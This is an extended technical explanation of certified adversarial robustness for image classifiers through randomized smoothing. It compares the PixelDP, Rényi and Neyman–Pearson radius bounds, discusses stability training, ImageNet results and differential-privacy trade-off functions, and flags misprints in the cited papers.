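Suppose the clean votes are 70 percent "panda", 20 percent "teddy bear" and 10 percent "teapot". At α = 2, m is 0.311 and S is 0.722. The nearest list in which "panda" no longer beats "teddy bear" has 43.1 percent for each of them and 13.8 percent for "teapot", at a divergence of 0.325. "Teapot" gains votes even though it doesn't win, because leaving it at 10 percent and giving the other two 45 percent each would give a slightly larger divergence, 0.338.

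The printed versions of this argument contain slips. The appendix of Li and colleagues writes −2m instead of +2m in the minimising shares, which would make them negative in the panda example. Cohen and colleagues restate the result in their appendix with the outer exponent 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α), and with the factor ½ outside the power. Taken literally, their formula would certify 2.15σ at α = 2 and 3.5σ at α = 3 for the prediction with p_A = 0.99, and any radius for a large enough α. They describe their own radius as only moderately larger than the Rényi one, so they evidently did not plot the formula as printed.

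### The radius and the choice of α

The attack can't change the answer if the divergence it creates is below the minimum:

αr²/(2σ²) < −log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m).

Solving for r gives the certified radius at order α,

r < σ · √( −(2/α) · log(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m) ).

The inequality holds for every α above 1, so one can compute the radius at many values of α and keep the largest radius. This requires no extra runs of the network, since p_A and p_B are the same for every α.

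For p_A = 0.99, p_B = 0.01 and σ = 1, the top two classes have all the probability, so the logarithm reduces to log(2m). At α = 2, m is the harmonic mean of p_A and p_B, which is 0.0198. The minimum divergence is −log(0.0396) = 3.229, and its square root, 1.797, is the radius.

| Order α | Divergence needed to change the winner | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 1 | 1.61 | 1.797 |
| 1.4 | 2.55 | 1.908 |
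| 2 | 3.23 | 1.797 |
| 10 | 3.84 | 0.876 |

A higher order makes the winner harder to change, but only up to a point: the middle column can't rise above −log(0.02), or 3.91. The divergence that an attack of given length creates keeps growing in proportion to α. The best compromise here is near α = 1.4. That α = 1 and α = 2 give the same radius is no accident. With only two classes, both formulas reduce to σ · √(−log(4 · p_A · p_B)), which is a handy approximation if one doesn't want to search. (Cohen and colleagues allow every α above 0. Orders below 1 are valid too, but they give smaller radii in these examples.)

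For the less confident panda, with p_A = 0.9, the best Rényi order gives a radius of 1.03σ, compared with 0.39σ for PixelDP. This is slightly smaller than the radius of almost 1.05σ from total variation distance, the crudest of the measures. At p_A = 0.99, the Rényi radius is larger, at 1.91σ compared with 1.32σ for total variation. As p_A approaches 1, the Rényi radius increases without limit, while total variation can never certify more than 1.35σ and PixelDP's formula never more than 0.57σ. The Rényi radius is still not the largest that p_A and p_B allow, because a single moment leaves much about the likelihood ratio undetermined.

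Li and colleagues state that their radius is strictly larger than PixelDP's, but they support this with a numerical comparison, not a proof. Both radii depend on the classifier only through p_A and p_B, so it is enough to compare them across pairs of these values. They took pairs that add up to at least 0.2, which always holds with ten classes, and searched a grid for the ε and δ that give PixelDP its largest radius. Their appendix omits δ from PixelDP's robustness condition, which looks like another misprint because no prediction could satisfy the condition in that form. The appendix also requires only that ε be positive, though the proof behind PixelDP's formula needs ε ≤ 1. Dropping this limit would favour PixelDP, but not by enough to matter. At p_A = 0.99 its formula would then reach about 0.80σ, still less than half of the Rényi radius.

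The bound seems to have stayed the same from the first version to the last, because Cohen and colleagues, apart from a misprint on their part, attribute to the 2018 version the same bound that appears in the 2019 text. Li and colleagues' 2019 additions include a reply to Cohen and colleagues.

### Training the network to ignore noise

The certified radius grows with p_A, so making the base classifier more consistent on noisy images increases the radius. This reduces the hard problem of resisting carefully designed perturbations to the easier one of resisting random noise. To improve resistance to noise, Li and colleagues use stability training, which other researchers had developed for classifying poor-quality images.

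PixelDP trains on noisy images with their correct labels. Stability training uses the clean image x for the ordinary classification loss and adds a second term that compares the network's class probabilities on x with those on a noisy copy x′:

loss = classification loss on x − γ · Σ_j P(j|x) · log P(j|x′).

The sum runs over the classes j, and P(j|x) is the probability the network gives to class j. The second term is small when the network is confident about the clean image and gives the same answer for the noisy one. The weight γ, which Li and colleagues set to 1, controls how much this term counts. They call this training, combined with noise at prediction time, "stability training with noise" (STN).

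Training for stability isn't a defence by itself. Adversarial logit pairing, which used a similar extra term to compare clean images with attacked ones, did not give robustness when others tested it. An earlier proposal to train on noisy images, without adding noise at prediction time, had failed in the same way. Li and colleagues therefore stress that noise at prediction time is essential. When they switched it off in their experiments, the network became vulnerable again.

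Better training and a better bound each increase the certified radius separately, but training adds more under the Rényi bound. Suppose that better training raises p_A from 0.9 to 0.99 at the same σ. The certified radius rises from 1.03σ to 1.91σ under the Rényi bound, and from 0.39σ to 0.555σ under PixelDP's formula. The increase is about five times as large under the Rényi bound because PixelDP's radius grows little as p_A approaches 1. Stability training doesn't require Rényi divergence, however, and all three certificates accept any base classifier, so PixelDP could have used stability training as well.

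### Experiments

Li and colleagues tested their method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, with two and seven convolutional layers respectively.

On MNIST with σ = 0.7, at least 51 percent of the test images kept their correct label under every attack smaller than 1.4. At that noise level, PixelDP's formula can't certify a radius above 0.40, however confident the network is.

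This figure is hard to reconcile with the sampling procedure Li and colleagues describe. They say they use 95 percent confidence limits for p_A and p_B, and that 100 runs per image are enough in practice. Even if all 100 runs agree, these limits are about 0.964 for p_A and 0.036 for p_B, so the Rényi radius is at most 1.46σ, or 1.02 at σ = 0.7. Certifying a radius of 1.4 takes nearly 500 unanimous runs. Presumably the figure comes from more than 100 runs, or from estimates that leave out the confidence limits. The bound is sound either way, but the exact percentage may not be reliable.

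The plots for both datasets include two weaker curves. One shows the same certificate without stability training, and Li and colleagues call the improvement from that training significant. The other shows PixelDP with its best ε and δ, which lies below the STN curves throughout. As in the PixelDP experiments, more noise allowed certification against larger attacks but lowered accuracy against small ones.

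Their most demanding comparison was with a method from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which analyses the network's internals. Wong and colleagues train a network to minimise a provable upper bound on its error under attack, and combine several such networks in a cascade to certify more images. On CIFAR-10, against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 2 brightness steps, the cascade cut this bound from 46.1 to 36.4 percent but increased the error on ordinary images.

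Li and colleagues compared the methods on Euclidean attacks. The table shows percentages of test images, and the attack sizes are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | MNIST, certified at 1.58 | MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, certified at 0.141 | CIFAR-10, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, single network | 43.5 | 88.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Wong and colleagues, cascade | 74.6 | 81.4 | 58.7 | 68.8 |
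| STN | 69.0 | 98.9 | 65.6 | 80.5 |

STN certified fewer digits but more pictures than the cascade, and it was far more accurate than either rival on clean images. The method of Wong and colleagues requires choosing the attack size before training, and training against large attacks greatly reduces its accuracy on clean images. Smoothing doesn't require choosing an attack size for training.

Li and colleagues don't give the σ behind the table's STN row. It can't be 0.7 for MNIST, because guaranteed accuracy at that noise level was 51 percent for attacks of size 1.4, and it can't rise as the attacks get larger. On CIFAR-10 the cascade appears more accurate on clean images than the single network, although both papers report the opposite about cascades. The STN guarantees are also statistical, with a small chance of error for each image, unlike those of Wong and colleagues.

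STN's certified accuracy on ImageNet was higher than PixelDP's. The comparison is between complete methods, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the bound and how much from the training.

Li and colleagues also attacked their networks, averaging the attack's gradient over many noise draws as the PixelDP team had. They also tried attacks designed on a different network, which don't depend on STN's gradients. They compared STN with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that had won a robustness competition in 2018. STN was slightly less accurate under small attacks and more accurate under large ones, and training it took much less computation.

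Accuracy under these attacks was noticeably higher than the certified accuracy. Li and colleagues suggested that the bound might not be tight, or that stronger attacks might exist but had not yet been developed. Cohen and colleagues had by then shown that the loose bound explained at least part of the gap.

### The reply to Cohen and colleagues

NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the paper as *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* in December 2019, ten months after the better bound became public. According to the NeurIPS meta-review (2019), the conference judged the work's novelty as though the paper by Cohen and colleagues didn't exist, but asked for a discussion of that paper in the final version. One reviewer still had doubts about the comparison with TRADES.

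Li and colleagues concede in their added discussion that the later bound is tighter for Euclidean attacks. They claim three contributions, which vary in strength.

"Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise" argues that stability training works better than training on noisy images with their correct labels, as Cohen and colleagues do. It cites its plots as evidence, but they label the weaker curve only "without stability training", so it is unclear whether that network saw any noise in training. The claim may well be right, but testing it requires training both networks on the same noise. The claim is also about training rather than the bound, and stability training could be used with the tighter bound too.

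Li and colleagues also tested their networks against real attacks and compared them with a leading uncertified defence. They say that Cohen and colleagues only discuss certificates, which is partly mistaken. The published paper by Cohen and colleagues includes an attack on smoothed classifiers, with an objective taken from the 2018 version of Li and colleagues' paper. But Cohen and colleagues say that effective attacks on such classifiers are outside their scope, and Li and colleagues examined such attacks in more depth.

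Li and colleagues also say that the proof by Cohen and colleagues is hard to extend to attacks that aren't measured by Euclidean length, because it relies on noise that is the same in every direction. The Rényi argument needs only a formula for the divergence between two shifted copies of the noise distribution, so it can use noise other than Gaussian. Laplace noise, for example, gives a certificate against attacks measured by the sum of the absolute pixel changes.

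## What is the largest radius that can be certified, and how far short do the earlier ones fall?

PixelDP and the Rényi argument both rely on a summary of how far apart the noise distributions around the clean and attacked images are. Cohen and colleagues instead look directly for the worst classifier that matches the network's vote share on the clean image. Suppose a network labels 90 percent of the noisy copies of a photograph "panda". Many other classifiers would give the same share, and an attack would reduce that share far more for some than for others. If the classifier that loses the most still has a majority for "panda", then so does every other one, including the network in use.

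### The worst classifier

To build the worst classifier, we choose the region A of images that it labels "panda". A must contain 90 percent of the clean cloud P and as little as possible of the attacked cloud Q. A point's likelihood ratio, Q's density divided by P's, measures how much probability under Q the point adds to A for each unit of probability under P. So we add the points with the lowest ratios first and stop when A contains 90 percent of P.

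Let S contain all points whose likelihood ratio is at most some threshold k, and choose k so that P(S) = p_A. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma (1933), every region A with P(A) ≥ p_A satisfies Q(A) ≥ Q(S).

To prove this, we can ignore the points that A and S share. Since P(A) ≥ P(S), the points only in A have at least as much total probability under P as the points only in S. The points only in A have more than k times their P density under Q, while the points only in S have at most k times theirs. So the points only in A also have at least as much total probability under Q, and therefore Q(A) ≥ Q(S).

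Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson studied the guessing problem, in which a statistician has to tell two distributions apart from one observation. They showed that, among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that most often identifies the second distribution compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold. A base classifier becomes a test between the clean and attacked distributions if we read "panda" as "clean" and any other label as "attacked". Its false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A, and it misses the attack with probability Q(A). For a fixed p_A, the best detector of the attack is therefore the classifier that returns "panda" least often under attack.

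For Gaussian noise, the likelihood ratio grows with t, a point's position along v in units of σ, so the points with the lowest ratio lie furthest in the direction opposite the attack. S is therefore a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to v.

Under P, t is a standard normal variable. For S to have probability p_A, the boundary must lie at t = Φ⁻¹(p_A), the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p_A. For p_A = 0.9 this is 1.28. Under Q, the average of t is s instead of 0, so S has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s). The lemma then gives, for any base classifier,

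Q(A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s).

For the panda at s = 1, the guaranteed share is 0.611. Total variation distance guaranteed only 0.517 for the same attack.

The worst classifier loses its majority when the attack moves the centre of the cloud onto the boundary. In the binary case, the certified radius is therefore the distance from x to the boundary, σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), or 1.28σ for the panda.

With more than two classes, a rival can also gain votes. The lemma works in this direction too: the region that has probability p_B under P and as much as possible under Q is a half-space at the far end, in the direction of v. The rival's share under attack is therefore at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s). The winner stays ahead as long as

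Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + s,

which gives the radius

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

In the binary case Φ⁻¹(p_B) equals −Φ⁻¹(p_A), and the formula reduces to the previous one.

For an image with 70 percent of the votes for "panda", 20 percent for "teddy bear" and 10 percent for "teapot", R is 0.683σ. The Rényi bound gives 0.577σ at its best order. If we combine the two rivals and set p_B to 0.3, the tight formula gives 0.524σ. Cohen and colleagues accept this smaller radius in their experiments because they found that the votes the winner doesn't get usually go to a single runner-up.

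The lemma isn't limited to votes. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, state it for any function with values between 0 and 1, so the bound on Q(A) also holds for the average scores that PixelDP uses. They also allow thresholds other than one half. A share that starts at p_A stays above a threshold τ for all perturbations shorter than

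σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Delattre and colleagues use a τ far below one half for a filter that must keep flagging unsafe combinations of text and image. A τ above one half is also useful. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can still bring the vote so close to a tie that a procedure with few samples can't name a winner and abstains. Keeping the winner's share above 0.6 reduces the certified radius by 0.25σ.

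### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For every perturbation v longer than R, they construct a base classifier that has exactly the observed p_A and p_B at x, but whose smoothed version changes its answer at x + v. This classifier returns "panda" in the rear half-space, "teddy bear" in the front one, and other classes in the strip between them. Because v can point in any direction, the region that can be certified is exactly the ball of radius R around x.

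The theorem assumes that p_A + p_B ≤ 1. This always holds for the true probabilities, but in practice p_A is a lower bound and p_B an upper bound, each with its own sampling error, so their sum can exceed 1. Suppose the bounds are 0.8 and 0.25. The two half-spaces would then overlap, and no classifier could have exactly these probabilities. The formula still gives a valid radius, 0.758σ, but not the largest one. If the top class has probability at least 0.8, no other class can exceed 0.2, and setting p_B to 0.2 raises the radius to 0.842σ.

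The theorem is about what we can conclude from two numbers, so it doesn't imply that a particular network is vulnerable just beyond R. How much robustness the certificate misses depends on the classifier, and Cohen and colleagues work out two extreme cases.

If the base classifier is linear and has two classes, the certified radius equals the input's true distance from the decision boundary, whatever the noise level. The boundary is flat, like that of the worst-case classifier, and smoothing doesn't change the classifier's predictions. Take an input at distance 2 from the boundary. With σ = 1, the share of votes for the winning class is Φ(2) = 0.977 and the certified radius is 2. With σ = 4, the share drops to Φ(0.5) = 0.691, but the radius is still 4 × 0.5 = 2.

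For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. One example, with σ = 1, is a classifier of single numbers that returns "teddy bear" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "panda" everywhere else. At x = 0, "panda" gets 54 percent of the votes, so the certified radius is 0.1. The interval contains the largest share of the noisy inputs when x = 0, so moving x in either direction only adds votes for "panda". The smoothed classifier therefore returns "panda" for every input, and its true radius is infinite. A suitable choice of interval makes the certified radius as small as one likes while the true radius stays infinite. Certifying a larger radius here would require more information about f, such as its vote shares at other points.

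Neural networks presumably fall between these extremes. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with perturbations longer than the certified radius R and succeeded on only some of the images. The attack took 20 gradient steps, with 1,000 noise draws for each. Some of the other images may be robust beyond R, but a better attack might have succeeded on them too.

### The three radii compared

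The table gives the certified radius for σ = 1 in the binary case, with the best ε ≤ 1 for PixelDP and the best order α for Rényi divergence.

| p_A | PixelDP | Rényi | Tight | PixelDP as share of tight | Rényi as share of tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.235 | 0.674 | 0.842 | 28% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 0.390 | 1.032 | 1.282 | 30% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 0.555 | 1.908 | 2.326 | 24% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 0.569 | 2.576 | 3.090 | 18% | 83% |

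Cohen and colleagues plot the same three curves. Their radius is 3 to 5.5 times PixelDP's and 20 to 25 percent larger than the Rényi radius. As the network becomes more confident, the Rényi radius slowly gets closer to the best one, while PixelDP's falls further below it.

We can also compare the vote share each bound requires for a fixed attack size s. To certify s = 0.5, the tight bound requires a vote share above 0.691, the Rényi bound 0.734, and PixelDP 0.956. To certify s = 1, the tight bound requires 0.841 and the Rényi bound 0.893, while PixelDP can't certify it even with a unanimous vote. Many images that a network classifies correctly under noise, but without an overwhelming majority, will therefore get a useful certificate from either of the later bounds but not from PixelDP.

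Sampling limits all three radii, because no finite number of votes can prove that p_A is 1. If all n votes agree, the best lower bound on p_A at 99.9 percent confidence is 0.001^(1/n). For 100,000 votes this is 0.99993, which gives a tight radius of 3.81σ. At σ = 0.25, the largest radii that can be certified with this many votes are 0.14 for PixelDP, 0.81 for Rényi and 0.95 for the tight bound. More votes help very little, since even the tight bound needs over 200,000 unanimous votes to reach 4σ.

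### Certified accuracy on ImageNet in 2019

Cohen and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image network, for their ImageNet experiments and certified 500 images at 110 seconds each. The table shows the certified accuracy in percent at each radius, with ordinary accuracy at radius 0.

| Noise σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
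| 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which is 0.95 for the first row and 1.91 for the second. (A summary table at the start of the paper credits the 19 percent at radius 2.0 to σ = 0.5. This must be a misprint, since no prediction at that noise level could get such a radius.)

The better bound may not explain all of the difference between the 49 percent at radius 0.5 and PixelDP's 59 percent at 0.09, because the two experiments also differed in the network, where the noise was added, whether scores or votes were used, and the image size (ResNet-50 normally works on 224 by 224 pixels, not 299 by 299). The noise level was about the same, but the number of runs differed. With PixelDP's typical 300 runs, even the tight bound can't certify a radius above 2.0σ at 99.9 percent confidence, roughly half of what 100,000 votes allow.

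The radius that can be certified grows with image size because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that a classifier for images twice as wide and twice as high can therefore use twice the noise and certify twice the radius, with the same predictions. The larger radius gives no extra protection against an attack that changes every pixel by a fixed amount, because the length of that attack also doubles.

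Cohen and colleagues compare the three bounds fairly by applying each to the same network, noise and votes. For their ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25, their own bound gives higher certified accuracy than either of the earlier ones. PixelDP's formula certifies none of their images at a radius of 0.5, because certifying that radius with it requires σ of at least 0.88. With σ = 1, ordinary accuracy was only 44 percent, so PixelDP's formula could not have certified more than 44 percent of the images at any radius.

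### Certified accuracy today

The formula for R has not changed since 2019, and more recent gains in certified accuracy come from better base classifiers. Many of these include a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. In this method, which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022, the diffusion model removes the noise from each copy in a single step, and an ordinary classifier then labels the cleaned image. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as one base classifier.

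The highest recent figures for Euclidean attacks on ImageNet come from Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. They observed that the diffusion model often misestimates the noise, so its outputs differ from the clean images the classifier was trained on. They therefore searched for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, and fine-tuned the classifier on the resulting images. Their certified accuracy is 74 percent at radius 0.5, 64 percent at 1.0, 40 percent at 2.0 and 29 percent at 3.0.

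They call these results state of the art, but they tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 74 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. On ImageNet, they compare their method only with that of Carlini and colleagues, whose fine-tuned version reached 68 percent at radius 0.5 and 59 percent at 1.0. For the version without fine-tuning, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports 64.4 and 52.4 percent at these radii. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 seems to have risen from about one half to between two thirds and three quarters.

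In the 2019 table, no single σ does well at both small and large radii. Sun and colleagues show that the best σ varies considerably from image to image, so they train a second smoothed classifier to choose it. Because the Neyman–Pearson argument is hard to apply when the noise varies with the input, they rely instead on another consequence of the Gaussian bound, that moving the input by a distance r changes Φ⁻¹ of a vote share by at most r/σ. This requires σ to stay constant around the image, so the final radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of σ provably stays the same and the radius within which the label does.

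On ImageNet, their fine-tuned system certifies 60.6 percent of images at radius 0.5, 48.0 percent at 1.0 and 17.0 percent at 2.0. The version without fine-tuning and with σ fixed at 0.5 certifies about 4 percentage points more images at radii 0.5 and 1.0 but none at 2.0.

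## Why was PixelDP's radius so small, and can privacy theory repair it?

For a prediction with p_A = 0.99 and σ = 1, PixelDP certifies a radius of 0.555, although the vote share is high enough to certify 2.326. Cohen and colleagues proved the larger radius without using differential privacy, but differential privacy also certifies exactly 2.326 if we correct two avoidable choices in PixelDP. PixelDP computed δ with a formula that gives far too large a value, and it applied the privacy inequality to the winning class instead of to all the other classes together.

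### How large δ has to be

PixelDP's calibration formula amounts to δ = 1.25 · exp(−ε²/(2s²)), for ε up to 1. We can compare this with the smallest δ that the definition of differential privacy allows. The inequality P(S) ≤ e^ε · Q(S) + δ must hold for every set S, so δ must be at least the largest possible value of P(S) − e^ε · Q(S). A point increases this difference only if its density under P is more than e^ε times its density under Q. The set with the largest difference therefore consists of exactly these points, which are the "bad" points of PixelDP's own proof:

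δ(ε) = P(bad) − e^ε · Q(bad).

Information theorists call this quantity the hockey-stick divergence, and Sarwate and colleagues show that it is the δ of differential privacy. As a function of ε, it is the privacy profile of the noise.

For Gaussian noise, the logarithm of P/Q is normal with standard deviation s, and its mean is s²/2 under P and −s²/2 under Q. The two probabilities are therefore values of Φ:

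δ(ε) = Φ(s/2 − ε/s) − e^ε · Φ(−s/2 − ε/s).

Balle and Wang published this formula in May 2018, three months after the PixelDP paper. They prove that Gaussian noise is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if δ is at least the value the formula gives, so no other analysis can prove a smaller δ. The formula holds for every ε ≥ 0.

The older calibration overstates δ because its proof bounds P(bad) without subtracting the second term, and because it replaces the exact tail of the normal distribution with a simple upper bound. In the case where PixelDP certifies 0.555, with ε = 1 and s = 0.555, the calibration formula gives δ = 0.246. The actual probability of a bad point is 0.064, and subtracting the omitted term leaves 0.013, so PixelDP's δ is almost twenty times as large as it needs to be.

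The missing term matters most when ε is small. At ε = 0, more than half of the first cloud is bad, however close the two clouds are. A bound that uses only P(bad) therefore stays above one half, while the exact δ(0) shrinks to zero as the clouds approach each other.

PixelDP added about twice as much noise as its guarantee required. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it set σ to 2.54 times the design attack size L, but by the exact formula, 1.33 times is enough. The ImageNet network that Lecuyer and colleagues built for L = 0.3 therefore satisfied the same ε and δ for attacks up to 0.57.

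To find what this costs in certified radius, we can keep PixelDP's robustness condition,

p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B + (1 + e^ε) · δ,

and change only the value of δ. With the exact probability of a bad point in place of the calibration formula, the radius for p_A = 0.99 rises from 0.555 to 0.98. With the exact δ(ε), it rises to 1.318. The ceiling of 0.57σ also disappears, since it came from the calibration formula and its limit on ε.

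### The votes for the other classes

The remaining gap, between 1.318 and 2.326, comes from how PixelDP uses the inequality. A better noise analysis cannot close it, because δ(ε) is already exact.

Suppose that ε = 1 and δ = 0, and that "panda" has 99 percent of the votes. PixelDP uses the fact that an attack can divide this share by at most e, which leaves "panda" with at least 36 percent. But any votes "panda" loses must go to the other classes. Together these have 1 percent of the votes, and by the same privacy inequality an attack can multiply their share by at most e, to 2.7 percent. So "panda" keeps at least 97.3 percent.

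In general, applying the inequality to everything outside the winning region A gives

1 − Q(A) ≤ e^ε · (1 − p_A) + δ(ε).

PixelDP's proof already contains this bound, because it limits the rival's gain in the same way. With two classes, that limit is enough to certify the prediction, since the winner can't lose if the rival can't reach half of the votes. PixelDP instead requires the rival's highest possible share to stay below e^(−ε) · (p_A − δ), the winner's lowest possible share under the weaker inequality.

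Next we choose ε to make the bound on 1 − Q(A) as small as possible. As ε grows, the first term on the right grows and δ(ε) shrinks, at a rate of e^ε · Φ(−s/2 − ε/s). The two effects balance when Φ(−s/2 − ε/s) equals 1 − p_A, which means that

ε = s · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/2).

At this ε, the term e^ε · (1 − p_A) appears once with a plus sign and once, inside δ(ε), with a minus sign. It cancels, and we are left with 1 − Q(A) ≤ Φ(s − Φ⁻¹(p_A)), or

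Q(A) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s).

This is exactly the bound that Cohen and colleagues derived from the worst-case half-space. For p_A = 0.99, it falls to one half at s = 2.326, where the best ε is s²/2, or 2.71. Since e^ε is then about 15, the share of votes outside A can grow from 0.01 to 0.15, and δ adds another 0.35, for a total of 0.5. With the same ε and δ, PixelDP's inequality guarantees A only 4 percent of the votes.

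The two proofs agree because both depend on finding the same threshold. The worst classifier in the Neyman–Pearson argument returns "panda" wherever the likelihood ratio Q/P is at most some k, and the best ε is log k. The set that determines δ(ε) is also a half-space, so varying ε moves its boundary. Privacy theory can therefore repair PixelDP's certificate, but the repaired proof is the Neyman–Pearson argument in different notation.

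The table shows the effect of each correction for p_A = 0.99 and σ = 1, always with the best ε.

| Value used for δ | PixelDP's condition | Bound on the other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration formula, ε ≤ 1 | 0.555 | 0.717 |
| Exact probability of a bad point | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Exact δ(ε) | 1.318 | 2.326 |

How much of the lost radius we attribute to each choice depends on which one we correct first. Bounding the other classes adds 0.16 to the radius if we keep the calibration formula and 1.01 if we compute δ exactly. The gains differ because the better inequality works best at ε = 2.71, far outside the range where the calibration formula is valid. Within that range, even a unanimous vote gives a certified radius of at most 0.74σ.

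The classifier's confidence matters too:

| p_A | PixelDP as published | Exact δ, PixelDP's condition | Exact δ, bound on the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.235 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| 0.9 | 0.390 | 1.049 | 1.282 |
| 0.99 | 0.555 | 1.318 | 2.326 |
| 0.999 | 0.569 | 1.42 | 3.090 |

The exact δ recovers nearly all of the lost radius at p_A = 0.8. It recovers only about a third at p_A = 0.999, because PixelDP's condition still allows an attack to remove most of a nearly unanimous vote.

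With more than two classes, the certificate needs a lower bound on the winner's vote share and an upper bound on the runner-up's, and each bound has its own best ε. The earlier example image, with 70 percent of the votes for "panda", 20 percent for "teddy bear" and 10 percent for "teapot", has a tight radius of 0.683σ. For an attack of that size, the best ε is 0.12 for the winner's bound and 0.34 for the runner-up's. Both bounds then equal 43.7 percent, so the certificate can't cover a larger attack. PixelDP's proof uses a single pair (ε, δ) for both bounds, so it can't reach this radius even with the exact δ.

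PixelDP's inequality does have a use when the winner has less than half of the votes. Suppose "panda" has 40 percent and each of six other classes has 10. The tight radius is 0.514σ. For an attack of that size, PixelDP's inequality with ε = 0.26 guarantees "panda" 22.1 percent, which matches the tight bound. The inequality for the other classes guarantees at most 19.7 percent, because the votes outside A are now the majority and have more room to grow. A complete repair therefore computes both bounds and keeps the better one. (The two are really a single inequality. If we allow a negative ε in PixelDP's version, it turns into the bound on the other classes, but by convention ε is never negative.)

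### One line for each ε

Plotting the two errors of the guessing problem against each other makes it easier to see why optimising over ε recovers the whole Neyman–Pearson bound. Let u be the false-alarm rate, the probability of deciding for Q when the observation came from P. For each u, the trade-off function gives the smallest possible probability of deciding for P when the observation came from Q. If P and Q are identical, one can only guess, and the trade-off function is the straight line 1 − u. The easier the distributions are to tell apart, the further the curve lies below this line.

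Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, made this curve the basis of a new definition of privacy. A randomized computation is f-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring inputs, the trade-off function of its two output distributions lies on or above a given curve f. The guarantee is thus a whole function instead of the two numbers ε and δ. For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are s standard deviations apart, the curve is

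G_s(u) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − u) − s).

If we treat the base classifier as a test, its false-alarm rate is 1 − p_A. Substituting u = 1 − p_A into G_s gives the lower bound on Q(A) that Cohen and colleagues had published three months earlier. The tight certificate then follows directly from f-differential privacy. The noisy image is f-differentially private with f = G_s, and post-processing preserves this property, so the prediction is safe if G_s(1 − p_A) is above one half.

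An (ε, δ) guarantee also fits on this graph. Dong and colleagues credit a 2010 paper by Wasserman and Zhou with the observation that such a guarantee is equivalent to the trade-off function lying on or above two straight lines:

1 − δ − e^ε · u and e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − u).

Both lines are functions of u = 1 − p_A. The steep one is the bound from the other classes, and the shallow one is PixelDP's bound on the winner. They are mirror images and cross at a height of (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε), which is never more than one half. The steep line is higher to the left of the crossing, where u is small and the classifier is confident. The shallow line is higher only to the right, where both are below one half, so with two classes PixelDP's bound can never certify a prediction that the bound from the other classes does not.

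Each steep line with the exact δ(ε) touches the Gaussian curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. The table shows the vote share that different lines guarantee for a panda image with p_A = 0.9 and an attack of size s = 1.

| ε | δ(ε) | Guaranteed share for "panda" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.517 |
| 0.5 | 0.238 | 0.597 |
| 0.78 | 0.171 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.601 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.240 |

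The line for ε = 0.78 touches the curve at u = 0.1, so it gives the tight value of 0.611. For a different vote share or attack size, another line would be best.

Trade-off functions are always convex, and a convex curve is completely determined by the lines that touch it from below. Dong and colleagues use this to show that, for symmetric curves such as the Gaussian one, a computation is f-differentially private if and only if it is (ε, δ(ε))-differentially private for every ε ≥ 0. Here 1 − δ(ε) is the height at which the touching line with slope −e^ε meets the vertical axis. Keeping all the pairs therefore loses nothing, but a single pair keeps only two lines, and the lines from PixelDP's calibration formula don't even touch the curve.

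Privacy researchers still report single pairs. In *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, de Fondeville (2026) plots the pairs against the full curves for Gaussian and Laplace noise. He finds the pairs generally looser, but considers them useful as a summary in a few interpretable numbers. A hospital, for example, has to describe its privacy protection to the public briefly. A certificate needs no such summary, because a computer can try every ε or evaluate the curve directly.

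A theorem by David Blackwell, which Dong and colleagues quote, shows that no other measure of closeness can do better than the curve. If the trade-off function of one pair of distributions lies on or below that of another pair, then some randomized processing step turns the first pair into the second. Any measure that obeys the post-processing rule must therefore rank the two pairs as the curve does, or fail to distinguish them. PixelDP's (ε, δ) and the Rényi divergence both obey this rule, so neither contains any information about the two distributions that the curve leaves out.

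### The certificate at ε = 0

When ε is zero, the smallest δ is the total variation distance, 2Φ(s/2) − 1. The guaranteed vote share, p_A minus this distance, falls to one half at a radius of

2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/4 + p_A/2).

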